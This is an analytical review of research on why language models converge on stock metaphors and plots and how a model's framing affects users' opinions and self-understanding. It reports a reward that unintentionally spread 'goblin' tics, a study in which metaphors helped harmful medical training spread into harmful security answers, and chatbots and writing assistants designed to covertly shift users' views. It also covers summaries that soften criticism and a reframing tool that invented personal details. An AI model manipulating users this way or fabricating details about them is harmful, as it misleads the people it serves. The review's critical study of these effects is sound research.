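In the resignation example, the invented retelling was "In the quiet you saw that you had to go, and you went." This closely fits the pattern in the table, in which a protagonist understands something and makes a choice that ends the story. The retelling leaves out the colleagues who were waiting for answers, since including them would require a subplot. A user's account constrains the model more than a fiction prompt does, so the percentages may not apply to retellings of users' experiences.

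### Training text

The simplest explanation for a model's favourite image is that the image appeared most often in its training data. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested two families of open models after each stage of post-training to find when their answers become alike. Answers to the same open-ended prompt were already very similar after the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers. The later stages, which use preferences and rewards, added little further similarity.

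They then tested base models, which have had no post-training. Llama 3.1 completed the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is ..." with varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. With the same phrase added, two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers. The preference was evidently present before post-training, and a phrase typical of a chatbot was enough to bring it out. Fortier and colleagues suggest that one of the three models may have needed less prompting than the others because its training text contained chatbot replies, so base models may have learned some of the preference from such replies.

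In another experiment, they added one metaphor per topic to a set of about 1,000 training examples. If the image was already the model's favourite for that topic, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. A single example of an odd image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model adopted it only after five to seven copies. Post-training apparently strengthens existing preferences much more easily than it creates new ones.

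In a preliminary analysis by Fortier and colleagues, an image's frequency in the training text did not by itself predict how strongly models converged on it. The experiments support the idea that this convergence originates in the initial training, but the exact mechanism is still unknown.

### Raters and reward models

Another common explanation is that people who rate answers prefer warm and vivid ones. Developers often use these ratings to train a reward model, which then scores answers in place of people. But the similarity between answers did not rise sharply in the later stages of training that Fortier and colleagues examined, so ratings are probably not the main reason answers are alike. Raters' preferences could still make answers warmer or more figurative without making them more alike, and those experiments did not measure warmth.

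Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of model answers, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models matched human ratings less well when people's preferences about an answer differed. Training a language model with such a reward model might favour an inoffensive style, but the result does not show that raters like metaphors. It remains a conjecture that they do and that this explains the comforting images in chatbot replies. There is better evidence that a reward can accidentally spread one particular image.

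### The goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff checked ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the release and "gremlin" 52% more common. The words appeared in metaphors, often as names for small problems. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when such words became more common again.

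This time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality setting called Nerdy. Its instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as in other responses.

The instructions explained only part of this, so OpenAI examined the model's reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. One reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but it unintentionally encouraged mentions of creatures too. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

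The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It also describes a feedback loop in which answers a model writes during training become examples for later training, which strengthens the habit. The example answers for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics.

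OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. The company resorted to instructing its coding tool, Codex, not to talk about these and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

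Before OpenAI published its findings, some users had a different explanation, that the model had picked up the words from its training text. Making Science Public's *Metaphors AIs live by*, a blog post from March 2026, collects their remarks. Claude, when asked by the blogger, likewise pointed to programmers' habit of blaming bugs on gremlins. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. The training text may still explain why the model associated these words with odd little problems in the first place, which would fit the finding that post-training strengthens associations a model already has.

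OpenAI's account relies on internal data that outsiders cannot check, and the company does not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. Still, there is a strong case that the reward caused the habit, because the goblins were concentrated in one personality and measurements showed that its reward favoured them. People noticed the habit because goblins are funny and out of place. If a reward favoured describing every setback as a journey, users would probably be much slower to complain.

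### Personas and earlier images

Instructions can also change a model's imagery without further training. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling images. The most common idea then accounted for about a third of the answers they could classify, compared with 48% under the plain request, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A persona can also have the opposite effect and narrow the range, as with the clay pots. Plots seem harder to change. Thennal D K and Hatzel told models what to avoid and made their word choices more random, but neither method made the stories much more varied.

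Models may also favour an image because it is already in the conversation. Since a reply depends on the text before it, a garden in an earlier message should make soil and seeds more likely later. Fortier and colleagues found that when the example metaphors in a prompt came from nature, the new metaphors that base models produced shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. The evidence from real conversations is mainly anecdotal. Making Science Public quotes a user whose AI agent called its home directory a garden and before long wrote, "i'm practicing being the soil right now". Models probably extend a user's image in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

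### When the prompt contains the metaphor

If a user's metaphor affects what a model advises as well as how it words the advice, the model may return the user's own interpretation as if it were an independent opinion. In *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, Flusberg and Holmes (2024) adapted materials from framing experiments on people, including some with figurative language, and tested them on then-current models. The models' answers showed some of the framing effects but not others.

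In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model recommended harsher policies when the prompt described crime as a beast and more constructive ones when it described crime as a virus. One example cannot show how large or reliable the effect is.

Their experiments concern metaphors in training data. They trained a model on harmful medical advice and then asked it about computer security. When they blanked out the metaphors in the medical text, 28.8% of the security answers were seriously harmful, compared with 47.1% when they blanked out the same number of random tokens. Metaphors evidently helped spread harmful behaviour from one subject to another, so they affect more than a model's style.

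Models also respond to framing that involves no metaphor. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose the same option 4.3% of the time under one wording of a prompt and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models answered inconsistently about the same facts when the assumption in the question changed. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe and a risky option, worded as a gain or as a loss. When they could read extra facts first, the gap in choices between the two wordings shrank in most models but rarely fell within the study's limit of 10 percentage points, and it grew in two.

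A user who writes "I got off a sinking ship" may therefore get different advice from one who writes "I ran out of fuel", even if both describe the same two weeks of silence. Direct evidence for this is weak, because the experiments used policy questions, factual questions and abstract choices. Someone could test it by giving a model three versions of the same account of the resignation, one with each metaphor and one in literal language, and comparing how often it suggests writing to the colleagues.

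## Does a model's framing change what users think about the world?

Text from a language model can change people's opinions on public questions, at least when they are surveyed a few minutes later. In most of the experiments that found this, researchers had built or instructed the model to push opinions in a chosen direction, so the results concern deliberate influence. The nearest thing to evidence about unintended influence comes from summaries and explanations that a model wrote without being asked to persuade. The experiments deal with policies, products and holidays, and only one project compared figurative language with a literal version.

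### Opinionated writing assistants

In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues gave people an autocomplete writing assistant that suggested the next few words as they typed, with suggestions that favoured one side of an issue. The suggestions affected both the opinions people wrote down and those they reported afterwards (AIhub, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023). Models have changed so much since then that the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

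The follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote short essays, some without help and others with an assistant that favoured one position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who used the assistant moved towards its position. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent this.

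Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the biased suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments. The researchers think this is because users in effect write the biased view themselves, which can change what they think. If so, a phrase that users borrow from a model may affect them more than one they only read. The assistants in both projects were designed to influence users, and did so covertly except where the researchers were testing warnings.

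### How the As-If Machine works

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used co-writing more openly in *The As-If Machine*. Their system, AIM, helps people write a story about their own life in a hypothetical future. The idea is that people may not support a policy against a risk they have never experienced, and that imagining the risk in detail might partly make up for the lack of experience. They designed AIM to influence users, although participants learned the general scenario before they began.

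Four agents, each a language model with its own instructions, divide the work:

1. The participant answers questions about their circumstances, and the system turns the answers into a profile.
2. The Initializer writes how the event might begin for this person. The participant sees this opening at the top of the page and continues from it.
3. The Predictor forecasts how the event would affect the person.
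4. The Storyteller joins the opening and the forecast into a plot, which goes to the last agent as background.
5. The Autocompleter reads all of this along with the text so far, and offers a short continuation when the participant pauses. The participant can accept it with the Tab key, change it or ignore it.

The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. AIM participants spent roughly six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, caused in the scenario by cuts to grants for training specialists. The second experiment, with 894 people, used a scenario in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's daily life.

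Each experiment had two control groups. One read an expert-written story on the same issue, so the researchers could test whether AIM does more than a conventional persuasive story. The other used AIM to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours, which controlled for any effect of just writing with an AI system.

### Closer risks, uneven attitudes

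Afterwards, participants answered questions about policy and rated how close the issue felt, for instance how relevant it seemed to their lives and how clearly they could imagine its effects on them. The table shows AIM's advantage over each control group in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Control group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
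| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The closeness effects are almost the same in both experiments. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means that about 64% of AIM participants scored above the average for those who read the expert's story.

The comparison with the expert's story was slightly uneven in the first experiment, because that story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, while AIM participants wrote about the harm from funding cuts. One of the closeness questions then asked how clearly participants could imagine cuts to scientific funding affecting them, which was very similar to what the AIM group had just done. The second experiment largely removes this concern, because both its stories described everyday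 life after an attack on satellites and the advantage was just as large.

Neither control group read the same scenario as a plain list of consequences, so the results do not separate the effect of the story from the effect of the information in it. This matters most for satellites, since many people did not know what depends on them. Among the participants who said what had worked, about a third described discovering such dependencies, often their own reliance on card and phone payments. A factual leaflet might have taught them the same thing.

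AIM changed attitudes much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this is because people had less settled opinions about satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the preceding two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to it. In the first experiment, among people who knew little about science funding, AIM's effect on attitudes was 0.32 SDs compared with the expert's story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. Among the others, it was close to zero. This difference fits their explanation and the earlier finding that metaphors have less influence on people who already know what they think.

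Still, the two experiments differed in other ways. The first measured attitudes with two questions. One asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and there is no obvious reason a story about future cuts would change that answer. The second used seven questions about importance, spending and willingness to oppose cuts. The researchers examined several other explanations and found less support for them, but they did not experimentally vary how settled people's opinions were.

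### Why the mediation analysis does not prove cause

AIM may have changed attitudes by making risks feel close. The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through a third variable, here closeness, from the rest. In the science-funding experiment, the estimated effect through closeness was 0.17 compared with the expert's story and 0.33 compared with unrelated writing. For satellites, the estimates were 0.24 and 0.54.

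The researchers assigned people to AIM at random, so the difference in closeness between the groups is an effect of AIM. But they could not randomly assign closeness itself. Someone who already favoured more spending on satellite security may have found the story more relevant for that reason, and someone who enjoyed the task may have given higher ratings on everything. Participants also answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so the timing does not show which came first.

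Compared with unrelated writing, AIM raised support for science funding by only 0.10 SDs overall, yet its estimated effect through closeness was 0.33 SDs. If both estimates are right, AIM must also have lowered support by about 0.23 SDs in some other way. That is possible, but people who felt closer may also have been more supportive partly for other reasons.

The researchers calculated how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away the result. It would need to produce a correlation between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes of about 0.40 in the first experiment, and of 0.56 or 0.62 in the second, depending on the control group. A weak hidden cause would not be enough, but a strong one remains possible. The same caution applies to their exploratory finding that closeness accounted for more of the effect than absorption in the story (narrative transportation).

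### Who supplied the thoughts and feelings

When early testers of AIM typed a phrase such as "I was", the Autocompleter sometimes finished the sentence with an emotion they did not have. Testers complained about this so often that the researchers instructed the agent to continue the story without describing what the writer thought or felt.

The finished stories reflect AIM's instruction not to supply emotions. AIM made 23,496 suggestions in the two experiments, and participants accepted 4,068, about one in six. The accepted text was rich in physical detail, with words such as "street" and "kitchen", while the participants' own sentences contained more words such as "feel", "wonder" and "panic". Neither experiment tested a version without the restriction, so it is unknown whether supplying emotions would have changed attitudes more or only annoyed people.

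Participants still complained that the system added things they had not intended. Unsuitable suggestions made up 34.6% of the substantive complaints about science-funding stories and 30.8% of those about satellite stories. Some suggestions interrupted the writer or kept returning to the scenario. Two people reported that the system invented personal details, including a call to an aunt who had in fact died. Others found the scenario unbelievable because a 14-month wait seemed too long or the satellite attack was "a bit too doomsday".

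AIM worked on average despite these doubts. Complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, where attitudes changed more. The amount of AI text that people accepted was unrelated to how close the risk felt or to their attitudes. This could mean that the opening scenario and the effort of imagining it mattered more than the suggestions. But the experiments can't confirm this, because participants chose how much to accept and no group wrote a personalised story without the suggestions.

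Some stories drew attention away from the policy. In the first experiment, 12.8% of substantive complaints came from people who had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a public issue. One had thought about funding "in my own life" more than about funding overall. Research on news distinguishes episodic framing, which follows one case, from thematic framing, which describes the wider pattern. AIM's stories are episodic by design, so a reader may vividly picture a late appointment but have little idea of how grants affect the number of doctors.

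### Letters that aroused empathy but changed little else

A story about a participant's future does not always change their opinions. The letters in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), by Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, were also designed to influence readers, in this case to support climate policy. The researchers analysed answers from 1,654 American parents. One group read a formal report on two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Another group read the same content as AI-written letters from a person living in 2050. For the third group, the letters were written as if by the participant's own child, and the model was given the child's name, age, gender and location.

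The report is close to a literal control because it was based on the same projections. Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050 than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents donated a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity. On the seven-point scale of policy support, the estimated differences from the report were -0.01 for the stranger's letters and -0.05 for the child's, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than about a fifth of a point. The child's letters did no better than the stranger's.

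The letters also had an effect the researchers had not intended. Parents who read them thought the good future less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. Letter readers also felt more strongly about both futures. Powdthavee and colleagues found the drop in perceived likelihood in an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating. It suggests that a text can arouse the intended emotion and still leave readers with an unintended belief about the world.

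The groups may not have been fully comparable. The analysis excluded people who had not opened both scenarios, which left 659 in the report group, 515 in the group given the stranger's letters and 480 in the group given the child's letters. If the groups started out equal as planned, more people were excluded from each letter group than from the report group. Parents who gave up on a letter may have been the least sympathetic to it.

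The letters differ from AIM in at least two ways that could explain the results. Parents read the letters, whereas AIM participants wrote much of the story themselves. Most American parents have also heard a lot about climate change, so their opinions were probably as settled as those of the AIM participants who knew about science funding and hardly changed their minds.

### Explanations that increased reliance

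A fluent explanation can make people follow a model more often without making their decisions better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short description whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned above a certain income. Everyone saw the model's prediction. Three of the four groups also read an explanation of it, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations were narrative only in that they were written in ordinary prose, and did not tell a story about the person.

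People followed the model's prediction significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none. The increase with the somewhat persuasive explanation was not significant, and the extremely persuasive one seemed to reduce the gain. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on questions the model had answered wrongly, which would explain why following it more often did not improve accuracy.

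Unlike the two persuasive versions, the neutral one was not designed to influence people. Its prompt asked only for a prediction and the reason for it, as an ordinary user might. Its result is therefore one of the few about influence that wasn't designed, although it concerns the effect of having an explanation at all, not of how the explanation framed the facts. Marusich and colleagues also used an older model, GPT-4o, whose predictions were right only about 70% of the time. Extra reliance on a more accurate model would do less harm.

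### A chatbot with a position on defence spending

In a conversation, a model can answer objections and adapt its arguments. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for lower spending, one for higher spending, and one stayed neutral. Participants rated their spending preference on an eight-point scale before and after the conversation.

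Average support fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for cuts and rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for higher spending. It also fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot, so most of the apparent effect of arguing for cuts may come from simply discussing the budget. Only the chatbot that argued for higher spending differed significantly from the neutral one, by 0.43 points, or about 0.4 SDs. According to the paper's abstract, both persuasive chatbots changed people's choices relative to the neutral control, but the paper's own comparisons do not support this for the chatbot that argued for cuts.

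Both persuasive chatbots had instructions to "persuasively convince the user" and to appeal to fiscal conservatism, but they argued for different conclusions with different arguments. Wise and colleagues still present the study as a test of framing alone, because none of the chatbots used misinformation. One participant, who raised their preference from 3 to 6, mentioned that a well-funded military can drive innovation and create jobs, which was a new argument to them rather than a new wording of facts they already had. The study shows that a one-sided conversation designed to influence people can do so.

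The paper also reports a backfire effect, in which people moved away from a chatbot that opposed their values. Of the 35 conservatives who heard arguments for cuts, 12 ended up wanting higher spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. Among liberals, 11% lowered their preference after hearing arguments for more spending, compared with 13% after a neutral conversation. The higher figures for resistance among liberals include people who argued with the chatbot and kept their original rating, which is weak evidence that the conversation pushed them the other way.

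A similar study, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), gave people chatbots deliberately designed with a partisan bias. It reports that opinions and budget choices shifted towards the chatbot's side, even among people who supported the other party, and that recognising the bias gave little protection. The chatbots apparently used much the same persuasive techniques and differed mainly in whether they framed an issue as one of security or fairness. This is closer to metaphor, since the two framings make different facts relevant to the same budget.

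### Figurative travel advice

In the most direct test of figurative language, *AI-Generated Recommendations*, Baek, Kim and Kim (2025) showed people screenshots of ChatGPT recommending holiday destinations in either figurative or literal language. To illustrate the difference, they contrast a beach that has white sand and blue water with one that "caresses your feet". The figurative versions were designed to influence readers, as travel advertising is.

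In the first experiment, 119 people imagined planning a Caribbean cruise. Those who read figurative recommendations rated their desire to visit the places at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.88 for those who read literal ones, a difference of about 0.4 SDs. In the second, which was about New Zealand and had 204 participants, the difference was smaller and not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.089). In the third, 259 people read advice about Seoul from either ChatGPT or a human travel agent. Figurative language increased interest when the advice came from ChatGPT (5.14 against 4.63), but not when it came from the human.

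Baek and colleagues suggest that people suspect travel agents, but not chatbots, of wanting to sell them something. If they are right, the same figure of speech could influence people more when it comes from a chatbot. However, in the second experiment, figurative language worked better on participants who thought of ChatGPT as similar to a human, which complicates this explanation. For their explanation to hold, a chatbot would have to seem human enough for its style to matter but not so human that people suspect its motives. The experiments did not test that combination directly.

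Wanting to visit a beach is also different from believing something about it. The researchers attribute the effect to more vivid mental images, and a reader can enjoy the image of a whispering lake in New Zealand without drawing any conclusion about the country. The crime experiments, by contrast, measured what readers concluded.

### When a summary changes the tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarise 1,000 reviews of electronic products and 1,000 news interviews. The summaries were not designed to influence readers. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. The final version of the paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues,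 2025), covers more models and reports 26.42%.

A change of label is a rough measure of framing because it does not show which words changed the tone, and some of the summaries may have just left out facts. Most changes were also modest. For product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make a product less attractive. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries, depending on the model, turned a negative review into a positive one. The models in the first version, including GPT-3.5, were small or old even at the time, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

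The same researchers later tested the effect on people. They chose summaries with extreme changes, for example from negative to positive, and had 70 people read either the summaries or the original reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original. The university describes summary readers as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

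The test shows that an unrequested change of tone can affect a decision, but the researchers selected the most extreme cases, so it does not show how much ordinary summaries affect shoppers. Reversals from negative to positive occur in about 2% of summaries. If only these reversals mattered, and each raised purchases by 32 points, they would add less than one point to purchases across all summaries. The more common shift towards neutral might offset that increase.

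The direction of a model's framing may depend on the product and the system. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Quan did not test how readers responded. A tendency to soften criticism would matter more than random changes of tone because it would push every reader in the same direction, most strongly for hotels with low ratings.

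### From deliberate to unintended influence

Text can influence readers whether or not anyone meant it to. If a chatbot wrote an opening like AIM's in an ordinary conversation, it could make a risk feel close in the same way. Studies of deliberate influence can therefore show what kinds of text can change opinions and under what conditions. They indicate that the effect is larger on unfamiliar issues, and that writing with a model may change people more than reading does. The studies of writing assistants also indicate that a warning is not enough to protect people.

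Studies that ask a model to write such text don't measure how often it does so unprompted. That would require counting cases in ordinary replies, and the counts so far come mainly from summaries.

The effect sizes for persuasive chatbots do not carry over either, even as an upper limit. A model trying to persuade plausibly changes more minds through argument than one that is not, since ordinary replies rarely press a single conclusion for six turns. But people also resist when they notice an attempt to convince them, as several participants did by insulting the defence chatbots. The extremely persuasive explanations did no better than the neutral ones. A passing image in a sympathetic reply gives the user little to resist, so it could have a larger effect than one would expect, or none.

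Researchers who measure only the average change in a group's views can also miss unintended influence. A persuasion experiment tries to move everyone in a group toward the same view, so the individual changes add up. Ordinary framing might instead lead one person who resigned to blame their employer and another to blame themselves, and these changes would cancel out in the average. If models tend to use the same few metaphors for similar experiences, people's views would be more likely to change in the same direction.

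The summary research comes closest to a workable method, because it first counted how often a model changed the tone and then tested some of those changes on readers. If the second step had used a random sample of summaries instead of the extreme ones, it would have estimated how much ordinary summaries influence readers. A similar study of chatbots would collect the replies that models normally give to people who describe a resignation or an illness, and compare each reply with a literal version of it.

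## What happens when a model retells a user's own experience?

People who read a language model's retelling of their own experience tend to report less distress, but they also recognise less of themselves in the text. This evidence comes from a few recent studies. In most of them, researchers instructed the model to change how people saw their experience, even if the purpose was to help. None of the studies compared a retelling with a literal control, and none had an independent record of what happened.

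### Cognitive reframing by AI

Cognitive reframing is a therapeutic technique that replaces a harmful interpretation of an event with a more balanced one. A person who feels like a complete failure after missing a deadline might come to see it as a setback they can learn from. When someone uses an AI tool for reframing, the model writes the new interpretation, which a client in therapy would work towards with a therapist.

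Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, studied a tool that writes the new interpretation in the user's own voice. In the summer of 2024, 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, spent 10 to 15 minutes writing about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then processed each text in several steps:

1. It listed the main thoughts and feelings.
2. It looked for distorted thinking, such as seeing everything as total success or total failure.
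3. It questioned those thoughts and wrote more balanced ones.
4. It acknowledged the feelings, inferred what the person valued, and suggested ways to act on those values.
5. It rewrote the whole account in the first person with these changes included.

Participants saw only the final text. The model's instructions were to keep the author's style but make the account "more positive, motivating". This goes beyond balance, since a balanced view of a bad situation may still be bleak. Some of the cheerfulness in the results therefore comes from the instructions.

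Participants answered the same questions after writing their own account and again after reading the model's version.

| Measure | Scale | Average change | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 1 to 5 | -0.61 | 61% fell |
| Positive feelings | 1 to 5 | +0.05 | 32% rose, 29% fell |
| Intensity of the emotion | 1 to 10 | -1.39 | 75% fell |
| Text represents my aspired self | 1 to 5 | +0.61 | 54% rose |
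| Text represents my current self | 1 to 5 | -1.29 | 68% fell |
| Text is my own writing | 1 to 5 | -1.93 | 79% fell |

Participants felt less distressed after reading the retelling, but their positive feelings barely increased. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the relief the retelling caused. Participants gave their first ratings just after exploring their "deepest feelings" about something stressful, when they were probably more upset than usual. Some of that distress might have faded within a few minutes whatever they read next.

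The large drop in ownership is also less surprising because the question was whether participants identified the text as their own writing, and GPT-4o had written it. The drop in how well the text represented their current self is more informative, because a text by someone else can still describe a person well.

### A mirror, another self or an outsider

Yang and colleagues interviewed the participants, who saw the AI in three main ways. Some described it as a mirror that returned their own thoughts in better order. One was struck by the word "often" in the retelling, because it captured a grey area that a flat statement would have missed. Another had never thought about a past relationship in terms of its benefits until the model used the word "beneficial", which she said helped her reflect. Yang and colleagues count this as mirroring, but the model had introduced the idea. A user can apparently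 experience a new interpretation as a clearer version of what they already thought.

Other participants saw the text as the work of another self, more positive and capable than they were. One said it made clearer "the person that I want to be". Another felt as if they were watching themselves act in a television drama, and the text's positivity made "my dark side seem even darker". When a man whose visa status kept him from visiting his family read that he could find ways to stay connected, he dismissed this as "empty talk".

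Participants also described the AI as if it were an outsider giving advice. One compared it to a stranger whose praise meant little. Another said some of its encouragement was like a friend's advice when you only want to complain, which sometimes helps and sometimes feels patronising.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the text's role depends on how closely it resembles the reader's view of themselves. A close resemblance makes it a mirror, a partial one makes it another self, and a weak one makes it an outsider. This idea fits the interviews, but it was also drawn from them, and no experiment varied the resemblance. Some participants described more than one role. The person who admired the word "often" also complained that the model was "putting words in my mouth". The roles may therefore describe reactions to particular passages better than they describe types of user.

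Several objections were to the word "I". One participant reacted to the first-person advice by asking, "Why are you trying to be me?", and others said they would accept the same suggestions more readily from a separate voice. But some found the first person more natural or intimate. A man who had felt judged by mental health professionals said the advice felt more like hearing his own thoughts. Chatbots usually address the user as "you", so their replies probably cause less of this resentment and perhaps less intimacy.

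### What the retelling smoothed away

One participant wrote about stress using a lot of metaphor. Her account followed her feelings from moment to moment, including a worry that lasted until the end, and she wanted to convey that tension. The model compressed this into what she called "a happy ending" and smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep".

Her case is roughly the reverse of the resignation example, in which the model adds a metaphor to a plain account. She had chosen the metaphors herself, and GPT-4o removed them, along with whatever they implied about her experience. The tidy ending resembles those in the model-written fiction that Russell and colleagues analysed. But GPT-4o had instructions to make the text more positive, so the study cannot show whether it would have smoothed her account without them.

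Other changes affected the facts or the participant's commitments. One person edited a passage about a meeting because the model had misinterpreted what they wrote. Another objected to a sentence that had them commit to embracing their identity, because they did not feel confident enough to say that aloud.

One man had written about failing to help a neighbour. The model's retelling described acting "together with my community", and he said this helped him to see the neighbours as allies instead of "a bunch of random people", which comforted him and made him feel less alone. But the model had only his account to work from, and whether the neighbours were allies depended on them. His relief came partly from a new belief about other people that may or may not be true.

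Participants could highlight, delete and rewrite parts of the text while a researcher asked about their reasons. Few people examine a chatbot's reply so closely. The participants also rated ownership before making these edits, so the study does not show whether editing would have restored it.

### Stories about someone like the user

An older experiment avoided the first-person problem by using stories about someone other than the reader. In *Perfectly to a Tee*, Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people aged 18 to 25 to choose a common negative thought and describe their circumstances. They randomly assigned each person to read either an existing story by a human writer or a version that GPT-4 had adapted to the reader's situation. In both, a character with a similar problem made modest progress.

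Among the 174 participants recruited online, belief in the negative thought fell by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale after the adapted story and by 0.26 after the human one. Among the 172 students, the difference was smaller and not significant (0.65 against 0.49). Readers rated the two kinds of story about equally authentic, although some complained of a mechanical tone or an overly positive ending. Others noticed that the adapted story matched their own details so closely that it could hardly have happened to anyone else.

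They were right to be suspicious. The model had instructions to introduce each story as "someone's experience", but it made up the details to fit the reader. One student found it reassuring "to know that other people struggle with it too". Other people surely do, but a story about an invented person isn't evidence of that. GPT-4 is long out of date, and today's models would probably give readers fewer clues that a story was artificial.

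### Several retellings and a second draft

A retelling can also be material for the user's own writing. The House with a Million Windows, a system described by Kommers, Hemment and colleagues (2026), in *The House with a Million Windows*, shows people several literary versions of their story and then asks them to write it again. It extends the restorying exercise that Rogers and colleagues based on a single plot, the hero's journey. The session takes the form of a text adventure:

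1. The user wanders through a wood at night and answers questions about their worries and character.
2. At a mysterious house, a character called the Gatekeeper asks for a true story of up to 300 words. The user checks a summary of it and rates how meaningful the story is on a scale with seven notches.
3. Inside, the user chooses three windows, one after another. Through each they read their story as the model Llama 3.3 has rewritten it, using rules based on a work by Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Edgar Allan Poe, Jane Austen or Langston Hughes. They can request corrections, and afterwards they can see which work and rules the model used.
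4. At dawn, the user writes the story again in up to 500 words and gives it a new rating. They can look back at the model's versions, but the instructions stress that this one should be their own.

The rules affect the plot as well as the style. In the Austen version, misunderstandings or hasty judgements cause many of the protagonist's problems, which get much worse before they are resolved. In the Poe version, a narrator who seems logical tries to justify past decisions while becoming less sure of them. The two weeks of silence before the resignation could be a misunderstanding in the first and a source of guilt in the second. A user who read both would at least see that the same events fit more than one plot.

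Forty people in the UK and Ireland tried the system, typically for just under an hour. Before and after, they completed a narrative identity questionnaire, which measures how strongly people rely on stories to make sense of who they are. The average score rose from 4.55 to 4.75. Kommers and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.67 (dz), which is the average change divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the individual changes. This measure can make a small rise look large if most people change by a similar amount. Dividing the rise by the SD of the scores themselves gives about 0.4, which is easier to compare with the differences between groups in other experiments.

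Every participant used the whole system, so there was no control group to show what caused the rise. People might score higher on the questionnaire after spending an hour on a story about their lives, even without reading any AI text. Writing the story twice could also have helped, as could the questions about motives. The Gatekeeper also suggests to users that "things always look different in the morning around here" before they write again. A fair comparison would need a second group that followed the same adventure and wrote both drafts but saw no windows. Even then, a higher score would not show that anyone's story had become more accurate.

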